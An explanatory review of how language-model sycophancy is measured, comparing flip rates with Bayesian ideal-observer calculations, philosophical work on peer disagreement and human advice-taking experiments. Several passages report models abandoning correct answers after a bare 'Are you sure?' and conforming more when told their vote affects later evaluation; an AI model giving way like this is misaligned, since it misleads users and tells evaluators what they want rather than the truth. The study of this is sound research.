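# Human advice-taking and conformity research as a baseline for judging how far language models defer

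## What is measured when a model gives way, and what it is compared with

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Their developers have trained them further to answer questions. Since 2022 researchers have reported that these models often change an answer when a user disagrees, a tendency usually called sycophancy. Suppose a user asks which planet has the shorter day, (A) Jupiter or (B) Saturn. The assistant answers A, which is correct because Jupiter turns once in just under ten hours and Saturn in about ten and a half. The user replies, "I think it's B," and the assistant apologises and changes its answer to B.

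A tester with the answer key will mark the assistant's final answer wrong, but that doesn't show that the assistant gave the user's opinion too much weight. The two figures are close, so the assistant may have been nearly undecided when it chose A. The user may also know the subject well, perhaps from teaching astronomy. An unsure person would often change their answer too after a colleague disagreed, and nobody would call that flattery. To judge whether the assistant moved too far, we need to know how confident it was at first and how reliable the user's opinion was, and a record of the two answers contains neither.

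Deference means moving one's answer toward a claim because someone made it, whether or not the move is justified. Sycophancy means deferring more than the claim's value as evidence justifies, or affirming something to please someone. The assistant in the example deferred, but it is not yet clear whether it was sycophantic.

Researchers have often conflated the two. Sharma and colleagues' early and much-cited study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), described sycophancy as matching the user's beliefs at the expense of truthful answers, and found it in five assistants that have since been replaced. By 2026 the word covered much more. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94.3 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed over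 which behaviours qualify, especially softened feedback and a comforting tone. The confusion also affects how models rank. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests responses to factual rebuttals, and as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests open-ended personal advice. The Jupiter case is an example of the most studied kind of sycophancy, open capitulation on a checkable claim, which 44 of the 70 papers cover.

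Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object to the word "sycophancy". It means fawning to gain favour, but none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the supposedly fawning responses. They prefer "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment". Their objection seems fair when a study only counts changed answers, and the term "deference" avoids it because it doesn't imply fawning.

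### Two test designs and the flip rate

Most tests on factual questions use one of two designs. In the first, the tester adds a claim to the prompt and compares the model's answer with the one it gives to the same question without the claim. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes these as matched prompts, in which only the user's stance varies. In the second, called pushback, the tester objects after the model has answered. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) uses both designs. It adds claims such as "I think the answer is B" to prompts, and its pushback includes "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which offers no argument or alternative answer.

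The usual score in either design is the flip rate, the share of answers that change after a claim or an objection. Researchers differ on which changes to count. Many start from questions the model first got right and count only harmful revisions, from right to wrong. SycEval counts beneficial revisions, from wrong to right, separately. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reruns that benchmark but leaves beneficial revisions out of its score because they are not clearly errors. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts every switch to the user's suggestion, because the model has no access to the answer key when it answers.

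Some of a model's movement toward a suggested answer may not be deference. Yao and colleagues included a sentence that mentions an option without saying whether it is correct, "One of the listed options is B". That sentence moved the models at least half as far toward B as a statement from a professor did. Without such a control, a tester would attribute the whole effect to the speaker, when part of it comes from mentioning the option.

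A further difficulty is that a flip rate mixes how far a claim moves a model with how firmly the model held its answer. Yao and colleagues separate the two by reading the probabilities that a model gives to each option. Let *a* be the model's own answer and *x* the option that the user names. The model's lead on the bare question is

lead = log p₀(*a*) − log p₀(*x*),

where p₀ is the probability before anyone has made a claim. The push is the amount by which the claim shrinks that lead. The answer can flip to *x* only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

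If two models each lose 2 units of lead when a user says "I think it's B", a model that began with a lead of 1 (odds of roughly 2.7 to 1 in favour of its own answer) flips, while one that began with a lead of 4 (about 55 to 1) still favours its answer by about 7 to 1. The user moved both by the same amount, but the flip rate makes the first look pliable and the second robust. This is common. Yao and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the assistants that developers made from them. The later training made the lead about two to twenty times larger, while accuracy mostly moved by a few points. The assistants therefore flipped less often when the prompt contained the user's claim, even though they gave the claim no less weight. Their larger leads also make their wrong answers harder to correct.

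### Three yardsticks

A model's change of answer can be compared with the correct answer, with what people do in a comparable task (the human baseline), or with what an ideal observer would do. The ideal observer's response is calculated from the model's own confidence and the speaker's reliability.

The verdict on a switch can depend on the standard used. Suppose the assistant in the Jupiter example starts at 55 percent for A and 45 percent for B, and the user, who has a known record of being right on 80 percent of such questions, says B. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, then puts B at about 77 percent. The ideal observer and the assistant both switch to B, which is wrong according to the answer key. If only 40 in 100 people with the same doubts and the same adviser would have switched, an assistant that switches every time defers more than people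 do, but exactly as much as it should. A switch can also be correct but unjustified, as when the user admits to having tossed a coin and the coin happens to land on the right answer to a question that the assistant got wrong.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for judging a change of answer by the support available when the model made it. Whether the new answer is correct can mislead in a single case, because good evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer and an idle guess is sometimes true. Over many questions these cases average out and correctness becomes informative, but only if the users in the test are right about as often as the model's real users. A test that pairs questions the model can answer with only false claims breaks that condition, and a model that ignored every user would get a perfect score on it.

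People are a flawed standard of good judgement because they commonly give advice less weight than would make their answers most accurate, a habit psychologists call egocentric discounting. A model that matches the human baseline may therefore still change its answers too little. Unlike the other two yardsticks, however, the human baseline shows whether a model's behaviour is unusual. It can also be used where no answer key exists. ELEPHANT, for example, used the same automated judge to score crowdsourced human replies and the models' advice.

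In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) calculate the ideal observer's answer from the model's own probabilities. They ask the model how probable an outcome is, how probable a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur, and how probable the outcome is given the evidence. Bayes' rule determines what the last figure should be, and the model's distance from it is the error. The method needs no answer key, so it extends to moral and cultural judgements. They also add a control in which the same opinion comes from an unspecified third party, to isolate the extra shift in the model's answer that occurs because the speaker is the user. The method tests coherence, though, and a model could be perfectly coherent while overrating what every user knows. Atwell and colleagues also note that when a model generally updates too little on evidence, an undue pull toward the user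 can bring it closer to the Bayesian answer, which they call being right for the wrong reason.

### Informational and normative influence

Why a judgment changes matters as well as how much it changes. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes informational influence, in which a person accepts what others say as evidence about reality, from normative influence, in which a person conforms to what others expect, in order to be accepted and avoid disapproval.

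Deutsch and Gerard had 101 students match the length of a line to one of three others, an easy task, after hearing or seeing the answers of three supposed fellow students. Those answers were wrong on 24 of 36 trials. Students who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors by following them, while students who sat behind partitions and answered anonymously by pressing buttons made 5.92. When another set of anonymous students was told that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, errors more than doubled, to 12.47. The lines were no harder to judge, and seven of these fifteen students mentioned unprompted that they felt an obligation to the group. Yet even the anonymous students with no group to please made more errors than people who judge such lines alone. Deutsch and Gerard attributed those extra errors to students treating the others' answers as information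 about the lines, much as someone who judges two lines by eye might think again after learning that a trusted measuring instrument disagrees.

In another of their conditions, students in the face-to-face setting first wrote down their own answer and signed it, which reduced their errors from 7.08 to 2.52. Tests that use pushback are similar in that the model has already committed to an answer. But Yao and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the assistants they tested. "I think the answer is B" overturned far more correct answers when it came after the model's reply than when it was in the prompt.

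The distinction matters in practice for a model trained on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate answers and training shifts the model toward the ones they prefer. Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that a response was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Training on such comparisons could teach a model to agree whether or not the user's claim provides any evidence, and the result would look like normative influence even if nothing in the model resembles a wish to be liked. It is unclear how much of the behaviour comes from preference training. Yang and colleagues scored three small open models on three benchmarks at each stage of training. The versions that had only learned to imitate example answers had sycophancy scores at least 92 percent as high as those of the preference-trained versions. Preference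 training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested for normative influence where no fact was at issue. Each model was assigned a preference for displaying either a banana or an apple in a room, was told that other participants favoured the other fruit, and then voted. Conformity rose in four of six models when the prompt stated that the ballot carried the voter's name, and in five when it added that the vote would affect later evaluation. Social stakes evidently change what these models produce. But going along with one's evaluators on a matter of preference is also sensible within the scenario, and the result does not settle how models respond when a user is wrong about a fact.

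### Two readings of the same switches

On one view, much of what researchers have measured as sycophancy is ordinary use of testimony, in which a model treats what someone tells it as information, as any listener must. Shapira and colleagues defend a version of this view, pointing out that models also adopt false claims attributed to experts and reference works, and that a user's own false belief sways models about as much when the user will never see the answer. Guo and colleagues provide different evidence for it. They put each question to a model up to 100 times to see how much its answers varied, then had a user suggest another option, chosen at random and always wrong. Models switched more often when their answers had varied. On economics questions, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B switched in 7 percent of the cases where it had given the same answer every time and in 77 percent of the others. Deutsch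 and Gerard had likewise found people easier to sway when they judged the lines from memory.

The opposing reading is that models give way where no reasonable listener would. Guo and colleagues have evidence for this too. On questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had answered identically every time, it still adopted the random wrong suggestion in 5.5 to 16.6 percent of cases, depending on the subject. They label these cases pure sycophancy, which is too strong, because a model can give the same wrong answer fifty times, and one that is often consistently wrong has some reason to listen. Nor is every switch by an uncertain model justified. The finding of Yao and colleagues is harder to explain as reasonable listening. When a user named an alternative after the model had answered, most of the assistants they tested abandoned firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues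 call this compliance, and a model whose response hardly depends on its prior confidence is not weighing the new evidence against what it already believes.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues accept that models give a user's bare assertion more weight than it deserves, but they dispute that the hope of approval explains it. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because instructions that made the models they tested less likely to follow users also made them less likely to accept correction from reliable sources.

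Recent definitions of sycophancy include this distinction. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls a response sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must have given a cue, such as a belief or an objection; the response must shift toward the cue; and the shift must degrade what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for instance by dropping a needed correction or claiming unwarranted certainty. A flip rate measures the first two conditions but not the third. Li and colleagues state that a model that shifts in response to new evidence may be updating as it should. Three annotators applied the definition to 48 examples, and their agreement on the final label was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable for a pilot, though the annotators were judging whole written exchanges. The Jupiter exchange clearly meets the first two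 conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on how sure the assistant was about Jupiter and how much the user knew about planets.

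## How far a reasonable listener should move

Bayes' rule combines a listener's initial confidence with the speaker's reliability. For a question with two possible answers, the rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

odds after the objection = odds before the objection × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the speaker would object if the answer were right, divided by the chance that they would object if it were wrong. If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and the objection should not change the listener's confidence. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more confidence the listener should lose.

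### One objector, then three

Suppose a listener is 90 percent sure of an answer, or odds of 9 to 1, and meets an objector who is right on 70 percent of such questions. The objector disputes 30 percent of right answers and 70 percent of wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3/7. The listener's odds should fall to 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9 to 1. That is about 79 percent confidence, so the listener should still keep the answer.

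When one person objects, a listener should switch only if the objector is more likely to be right than the listener was before hearing the objection. With two options, a listener who is 60 percent confident should fall to 39 percent after an objection from someone who is right 70 percent of the time, and should therefore switch. The test also works with more than two options, as long as the listener's doubts and the objector's mistakes are spread evenly across the remaining answers.

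In the terms used earlier, the objection should reduce the listener's lead by about 0.85, however large the lead, so it should change loosely held answers but not firm ones. Most of the assistants Yao and colleagues tested did not show this pattern when a user named an alternative after the reply.

If three such people object independently, so that one person's mistake makes another's no more likely, their likelihood ratios multiply. The odds become 9 × (3/7)³, or about 0.71 to 1, and the listener's confidence drops to about 41 percent, so the listener should switch. Two objectors would lower confidence only to 62 percent.

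If the second and third people copied the first, however, they would have objected whenever the first did, whether the answer was right or wrong. Their objections would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the listener's confidence should stay at 79 percent. If each of them copies the first person half the time and otherwise judges alone, confidence should fall to about 69 percent. Copying one time in ten brings the listener back to roughly even odds, so in this example a small departure from independence determines whether the listener should change the answer.

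In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) takes a real case from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Nearly all philosophers of Cohen's generation who trained at Oxford accepted that there is an important distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic ones. Those who trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen could not believe this was an accident. Kelly concludes that students who hold a view because their teacher held it add nothing to the evidence the teacher's opinion already provides. The students may be reliable, even more reliable than if they had worked alone, but counting their opinions separately would count the teacher's opinion many times.

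Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, relied on this principle to warn novices against simply counting how many experts are on each side of a disagreement. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but replies that the principle is not true in general. It can fail when a follower repeats some claims and not others. Suppose a second person hears the first objection, checks it, and repeats it 90 percent of the time when it is correct and 45 percent of the time when it is mistaken. The two opinions are far from independent, but the second still has a likelihood ratio of 1/2 and should lower the listener's confidence from 79 percent to about 66 percent.

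The same reasoning applies to a single user who objects three times in a row. The second and third objections should move the listener further only to the extent that people who are right persist more often than people who are wrong.

### What "Are you sure?" is worth

Even a bare "Are you sure?" can be evidence that an answer is wrong, depending on how much more often people challenge wrong answers than right ones. Suppose users ask it after 40 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones. The likelihood ratio is 1/4, so a listener who was 90 percent sure should drop to about 69 percent confidence. That is a larger drop than the objector in the first example caused, because these users seldom question a right answer. If they questioned 30 percent of right answers, the listener's confidence should fall only to about 87 percent.

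A tester who challenges every answer, right or wrong, provides no evidence about whether an answer is right, so a listener who knew this should not move. Without knowing this, the listener can only go by how people usually behave. Some of the movement in such a test may therefore be a response that is sensible with ordinary users but does no good in the test.

A listener can also lose confidence in an answer without having a better one. Suppose a listener gives one of four options 60 percent and each of the others about 13 percent. The same challenge, with its ratio of 1/4, should cut the first option to 27 percent and raise the others to 24 percent each. The original answer is now probably wrong, but it is still the best one available. After a bare challenge, the listener should switch only if there was a close runner-up or if rechecking the problem reveals a mistake. In the second case,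 the new reasoning justifies the switch, and the listener has not deferred to anyone.

An opinion should lead a listener to the same conclusion whether it comes in the prompt or after the reply, because multiplying the same likelihood ratios in a different order gives the same result. Timing sometimes carries information, though. A user who still disagrees after reading the assistant's reasons has considered more than one who spoke first, which could justify a somewhat larger move after a reply, provided the reply gave reasons worth considering.

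### The weight to give a numerical estimate

For numbers, a listener can move part of the way. If someone first puts the distance between two cities at 400 kilometres, hears an adviser say 500 and settles on 430, the weight of advice is 0.3. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, worked out what the weight should be in a judge-advisor experiment. They assume that each person's estimates scatter around the true value without leaning high or low, and that the two people's errors are independent. Write σ_J² for the judge's error variance, which is the average squared error of the person receiving the advice, and σ_A² for the adviser's. The weight that makes the final estimate most accurate is

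w = σ_J² / (σ_J² + σ_A²).

The less accurate the judge is relative to the adviser, the more weight the advice deserves. If the judge's error variance is 3 and the adviser's is 1, the advice should get a weight of 0.75. If the variances are equal, it should get 0.5.

The best weight is 0.5 because averaging lets errors cancel. When both people have the same error variance and the judge gives the advice weight w, the variance of the final estimate is (1 − w)² + w² times that of either person alone. Ignoring the advice or adopting it completely gives 1, while meeting halfway gives the minimum, 0.5. Giving the advice too little weight increases the error, but only slightly near the optimum. Even a weight of 0.25 gives 0.625, which is three quarters of the available improvement.

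Real errors are often correlated, since people consult the same reference works and make the same natural slips. If ρ is the correlation between the two parties' errors, minimising the variance in the same way gives

w = (σ_J² − ρσ_Jσ_A) / (σ_J² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Jσ_A).

Two equally accurate parties should still meet halfway if the correlation between their errors is below 1, because neither estimate deserves more weight, but they gain less from averaging as the correlation rises. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging removes only 10 percent of the error variance, compared with 50 percent when the errors are independent. When one party is more accurate, correlation shifts weight toward that party. The table gives the best weight on advice for several pairings, where "typical error" is the square root of the error variance.

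| Judge's typical error compared with the adviser's | Weight if errors are independent | Weight if errors correlate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| One half | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Twice | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Three times | 0.90 | 0.99 |

An adviser who knows less than the judge can still help, because their errors partly offset the judge's. But they help little if they mostly make the same mistakes as the judge, only larger. If the adviser's errors are typically twice as large as the judge's and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the judge should give the advice no weight.

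A judge rarely knows these variances, so Bednarik and Schultze compared three strategies for judges who misperceive their ability relative to the adviser's: weighting by perceived ability, averaging, and choosing whichever estimate seems better. Averaging did best when the difference in ability was small or hard to detect. Weighting did better once the difference was moderate, even with sizeable misperceptions. For instance, when the judge's error was 50 percent larger than the adviser's, weighting still beat averaging if the judge misjudged the difference by 50 percent in either direction. Choosing did best only in a few extreme cases, because picking the wrong person adds so much error.

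Averaging is thus a good policy for people who don't know which of them is more accurate. But if the adviser's error variance is more than three times the judge's, averaging makes the judge less accurate than ignoring the advice would.

### Knowledge and honesty

A speaker's reliability depends on honesty as well as knowledge. Someone who knows the answer 90 percent of the time but asserts the opposite of what they believe in a quarter of conversations will give the right answer only 70 percent of the time. The objector in the first example could be such a person, and the listener should respond in the same way.

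In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery defends egocentric discounting, the tendency to give advice less weight than one's own opinion. Jaquiery accepts that participants in advice experiments would do better if they took more advice, but argues that they bring expectations from a world in which too much trust can do great harm. Evolution and culture may have favoured relying on one's own information by default. People do adjust to what they know about a speaker's motives, and participants in one of Jaquiery's experiments gave less weight to an adviser who they were told might mislead them. Discounting might therefore be useful in general, but that doesn't make it accurate in a laboratory where the adviser is honest. Whether it suits a chat assistant depends on how many of the assistant's users are trying to mislead it.

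### When equals disagree

Philosophers have argued mostly about disagreement between epistemic peers, people who are equally likely to be right about the question. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each share is $43, and another gets $45. They have done this many times and usually agree, and when they don't, each is right equally often. Neither is tired or feels more confident than usual. Christensen concludes that each should now think the two answers about equally likely. He compares the friends to two watches of the same make and track record, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20, and argues that wearing one of them is no reason to trust it more.

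*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) calls this position the equal weight view. Elga's main argument for it is a thought experiment in which you and a friend, whom you consider equally good at judging races, watch many races and never learn the results. If you could reasonably be 70 percent confident in your own judgment each time you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you would expect to have been right in about seventy, and you would conclude that you were the better judge. But you would have learned only that your friend often disagreed with you. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that the figure must be 50 percent.

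His general principle also covers people who are not peers. When you learn that someone disagrees with you, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have expected to be, setting aside your reasoning on the question, if such a disagreement arose. That expectation should reflect the circumstances. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you would have expected to be right in 80 percent of your hot-weather disagreements, you should be 80 percent confident that you are right when the two of you disagree on a hot day.

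This gives the same answer as Bayes' rule in the first example. Suppose a listener who is right on 90 percent of two-option questions and a speaker who is right on 70 percent independently answer a hundred of them. On average they disagree on 34, and the listener is right on 27 of those, or 79 percent. The equal weight view therefore gives their opinions equal weight only if they are equally reliable.

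The principle depends on setting aside the disputed reasoning when deciding who probably made the mistake. Christensen defends this requirement because, without it, anyone could dismiss an objector just for reaching the wrong answer. He tests it on a case in which a friend says each share of the bill is $450, which is more than the whole bill. He argues that you can dismiss that answer because of the kind of reasoning each of you used. You made a quick check against the total, which is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and your friend apparently did not.

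Another of Christensen's cases shows that being very sure is not enough by itself to justify keeping your view. A friend holds one ticket in a lottery of a million, and the ticket's number is the sum of three figures printed on it. You each add up the figures, and you conclude that she has lost while she concludes that she has won. You began with excellent grounds for thinking she had lost, but Christensen argues that your confidence should now fall a long way. By Bayes' rule, if each of you makes an adding mistake one time in a hundred, and a wrong sum is equally likely to be any of a million numbers, the chance that she has won is about even. Her claim is strong evidence because a mistake would hardly ever produce the winning number. An objection that names one specific answer among very many can deserve far more weight than the speaker's general reliability suggests.

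### Kelly's reply

Kelly objects that under the equal weight view, the original evidence no longer affects what peers should believe once they know they disagree. He imagines two peers who study the same evidence for a hypothesis. One gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.2, which the evidence supports, and the other carelessly gives it 0.8. If both must move to 0.5, the peer who reasoned well has to change as much as the one who reasoned badly. Worse, if the evidence supports 0.3 and the peers misread it as supporting 0.7 and 0.9, splitting the difference makes 0.8 the reasonable view for both.

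Kelly's alternative is the total evidence view, on which what a person should believe depends on both the original evidence and how others read it. An opinion is evidence because, like the color of litmus paper, it tends to go with the truth, but it does not automatically cancel the other evidence. Even a person who reasoned correctly should not ignore a peer who disagrees. Kelly describes a mathematician who has a valid proof, which one colleague after another independently judges unsound. The mathematician should lose some confidence after the first rejection and should not remain practically certain after all of them. As more independent peers give their opinions, those opinions make up more of the total evidence, until they can outweigh the original evidence almost entirely.

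Kelly also answers the argument about the races. On his view, how far you may favour your own answer depends on how well the evidence supports it in each case, so he does not permit a standing policy of trusting yourself 70 percent of the time. In a close race, the only evidence is how the finish looked to each person, and it is evenly balanced once they compare notes. Kelly agrees with Elga that each should then be 50 percent confident in their own answer.

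The two sides therefore disagree about whether you may count the quality of your own reasoning when deciding who made the mistake. Kelly argues persuasively that good reasoning should count for something, but he concedes that people can't always tell when they have reasoned well. A listener who relies on reasoning that only seems good will make the error that Elga and Christensen want to prevent. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* calls Kelly's challenge ingenious but still maintains that something close to equal weight must be right.

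The dispute affects which number any calculation of an ideal observer's answer should start from. Suppose a model reports 90 percent confidence on a set of questions but gets only 70 percent of them right, and a user who is also right 70 percent of the time disagrees. If the calculation starts from the reported confidence, as in the method of Atwell and colleagues, the model should end at 79 percent. If it starts from the model's record, as Elga and Christensen would recommend, the model should end at 50 percent. Kelly's view would require assessing how strongly the model's evidence supports its answer, which is harder but sometimes possible in mathematics. On that view, a model with a valid derivation could be right to remain well above 50 percent after an equally able user disagrees.

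Such calculations should not treat the equal weight view as plain averaging of probabilities. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) points out that in Elga's framework the result can depend on whether one responds to the disagreement before or after taking in other evidence. For example, if two people with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 average them to get 0.5, then take in evidence that multiplies the odds by 4, they end at 0.8. If they both take in the evidence first and then average, they end at about 0.72. Elga notes that his view does not in general amount to averaging. Multiplying likelihood ratios avoids this dependence on order.

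### Does a stranger's word need support?

All of these calculations require an estimate of the speaker's reliability, and an assistant talking to a stranger often has little to base one on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a long dispute about what to do in that case. Reductionists, following David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, and that those reasons can't rest on what other people have said. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is a reason for doubt.

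Non-reductionists object that reductionism makes it hard to explain how a small child learns from its parents, or how a newly arrived traveller can trust a passer-by's directions to the hotel. Reductionists reply that non-reductionism apparently allows a reader to believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. In terms of Bayes' rule, the two sides disagree about how far from 1 the likelihood ratio should be when the hearer knows nothing about the speaker.

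Reductionists and non-reductionists disagree much less when the listener already has good evidence against the claim. A reductionist will ask why the speaker should be believed, and a non-reductionist will accept that strong contrary evidence defeats the presumption in the speaker's favour. Neither view requires an assistant that knows how fast Jupiter and Saturn turn to give way to an unsupported "I think it's B". The dispute matters more when the listener has no prior view, as when a user describes their job or family. A non-reductionist then starts from trust, while a reductionist can still justify belief from context, such as the fact that people usually know what their own job is.

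A related dispute is about speakers who know much more than the listener. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view, defended by Linda Zagzebski and others, that an authority's word should replace the listener's own reasons. Critics such as Jennifer Lackey reply that it should only be added to them, however strong it is, because otherwise a person could be justified in believing something outrageous on the word of a normally reliable pastor. Suppose a listener is 90 percent sure of one of two answers, and an authority who is right 95 percent of the time gives the other. If the authority's word replaces the listener's reasons, the listener should be 95 percent confident in the authority's answer. If it is added to the listener's reasons, and those rest on evidence independent of the authority's, the listener should switch to the authority's answer with only 68 percent confidence.

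### When one party knows more

One person can know more than another by judging evidence better or by having more of it, and the two call for different responses. Christensen mentions a child who is just learning arithmetic and gets $45 where you got $43. You may keep your answer almost unchanged because you know the child is generally worse at arithmetic than you are. He also imagines a friend who thinks you probably had cereal for breakfast, when you clearly remember bacon and eggs. The friend may be as clever as you are but lacks your evidence, so you again have little or no reason to move.

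Elga considers a listener who has extra evidence but less skill. His example is a person who normally trusts the weather forecaster completely, but who has been secretly seeding the clouds. The forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5 percent. The person should adopt the probability the forecaster would give after learning about the seeding, rather than the 5 percent figure or their own guess. An assistant could be in the same position if it knows that a guideline a cardiologist relies on has changed. It should try to estimate what the cardiologist would think after hearing of the change, which may be very different from the cardiologist's stated view.

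Neither the philosophers' positions nor the formula for numerical estimates sets one weight for every speaker. Elga's principle starts from how often each party would be right in such a disagreement, and Kelly adds the strength of the parties' evidence. The dispute over testimony concerns what to assume when the listener can't tell how reliable the speaker is. In the formula, the best weight can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, or slightly below 0 when a much worse adviser shares most of the listener's errors.

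Human experiments are a limited guide to how far a language model should move. Bednarik and Schultze note that averaging is the right policy when judge and adviser come from the same population and nobody knows which of them is better. In that setting, a weight of 0.5 on advice is a fair standard, and researchers can call a person who gives advice much less weight too stubborn. A language model does not come from the same population as its users. It knows more than most users about subjects such as the rotation of planets, but much less than any user about that person's own life, such as what their landlord said yesterday.

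Suppose a model's typical error is a third of the user's on one question and three times the user's on another. If their errors are independent, the right weights on the user's answer are 0.1 and 0.9. A model that used a weight of 0.5 for both questions would match the correct average but be wrong on each question. On the first question, its error variance would be two and a half times what it would have been if it had ignored the user.

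Even if people weighed one another's advice perfectly, the percentage weight they gave it would not be the right one for a model. A model with better grounds for its first answer can reasonably move less than people do. A fairer test varies how much the speaker knows relative to the model and checks whether the model gives more weight to speakers who know more.

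## Experiments on how much weight people give to advice

Psychologists usually study how people use advice with a judge-advisor experiment, in which a judge estimates a number, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final estimate. The advisor is usually a stranger who answered the same question earlier and didn't intend the answer as advice.

### One answer, step by step

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. In the first phase, each student typed a best estimate for every question. In the second, the computer repeated the questions and showed the student's own estimate beside one picked at random from 50 estimates by other students. The student then gave a final answer. The students did not learn the correct dates during the experiment. Yaniv paid a small bonus for each final answer more accurate than average, so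 the students had a reason to use the advice well.

One question asked when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a student first says 1905, sees an adviser's estimate of 1830 and settles on 1885. The weight of advice is

(final − first) / (advice − first) = (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = 20/75 ≈ 0.27.

The canal opened in 1869. The student's first estimate was 36 years too late and the adviser's was 39 years too early, so moving halfway to the advice would have put the student within two years of the correct date. The student's final answer, 1885, was 16 years off.

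The average weight in Yaniv's experiment was also 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. The advisers were about as accurate as the students, and Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best average weight would have been 0.44. The students showed egocentric discounting, but it made their estimates only slightly less accurate. The advice still cut their average error from 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced the remaining error by only 3 to 6 percent.

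The measure is undefined when the judge and the adviser give the same estimate, and it becomes erratic when they nearly agree. For example, a judge who says 100, hears 101 and ends on 103 has a weight of 3. Many researchers cut such values back to 1 and count any move away from the advice as 0. Counting those moves as 0 makes people look slightly more receptive than they are, but few answers fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

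### The average across studies

Bailey and colleagues (2023) pooled 346 results from 129 datasets, covering 17,296 people, in a meta-analysis of judge-advisor experiments. On average, people moved 39 percent of the way toward the advice (95 percent confidence interval: 37 to 42 percent). Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024) note in *Advice taking when the stakes are high* that a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal had put the usual figure at 20 to 30 percent.

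The mix of questions may explain part of the difference. When people had no specific information about the adviser, they moved 35 percent of the way toward the advice on questions with one correct answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55 percent on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts and ratings of a service. But even 35 percent is above the older range. The true average may also be lower than 39 percent, because the pattern of published results suggests that some studies that found low weights are missing.

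People's beliefs about the adviser had the largest effect. They moved 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the description suggested it was low quality, 37 percent when the description was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. The difference between low and neutral is small, and the statistical evidence for it is weak. The meta-analysis found no effect of the judge's age, sex or how individualistic their culture was, though few of the studies included children or people over 65.

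The figure of 48 percent is too low for advisers who are more accurate than the judge, although it looks close to ideal. If the experts' typical error was half the judge's and the novices' was twice the judge's, the weight should have risen by 60 percentage points, from 20 percent for novices to 80 percent for experts, but it rose by only 16. People would then have given the experts far too little weight and the novices somewhat too much. The true shortfall is uncertain because labels such as "expert" and "novice" don't specify how large anyone's errors are.

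Results also varied widely between experiments and between conditions of the same experiment. Based on the variation Bailey and colleagues estimated, about 95 percent of conditions should have an average weight between 0.07 and 0.71. A language model with a weight of 0.6 would be well above the human average but within the range expected across human experiments.

### What the average hides

Few people move 39 percent of the way toward the advice. Weights tend to cluster at 0, where the judge ignores the advice, at 1, where the judge adopts it, and around 0.5, where the judge splits the difference. Løhre and Halkjelsvik report that participants ignored the advice 25 to 60 percent of the time and adopted it completely 2 to 13 percent of the time across four studies, one by Soll and Larrick in 2009 and three others that Himmelstein reviewed in 2022. In Soll and Larrick's study, participants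 roughly split the difference 17 to 25 percent of the time.

Helmer, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies. Their "dual hurdle" model treats the response to advice as two steps. The judge first chooses whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and then, if compromising, decides how far to move. Compromise was the most common choice overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. The overall result is compatible with Soll and Larrick's lower figure for splitting the difference, because Helmer and colleagues count any partial move toward the advice as a compromise, however small.

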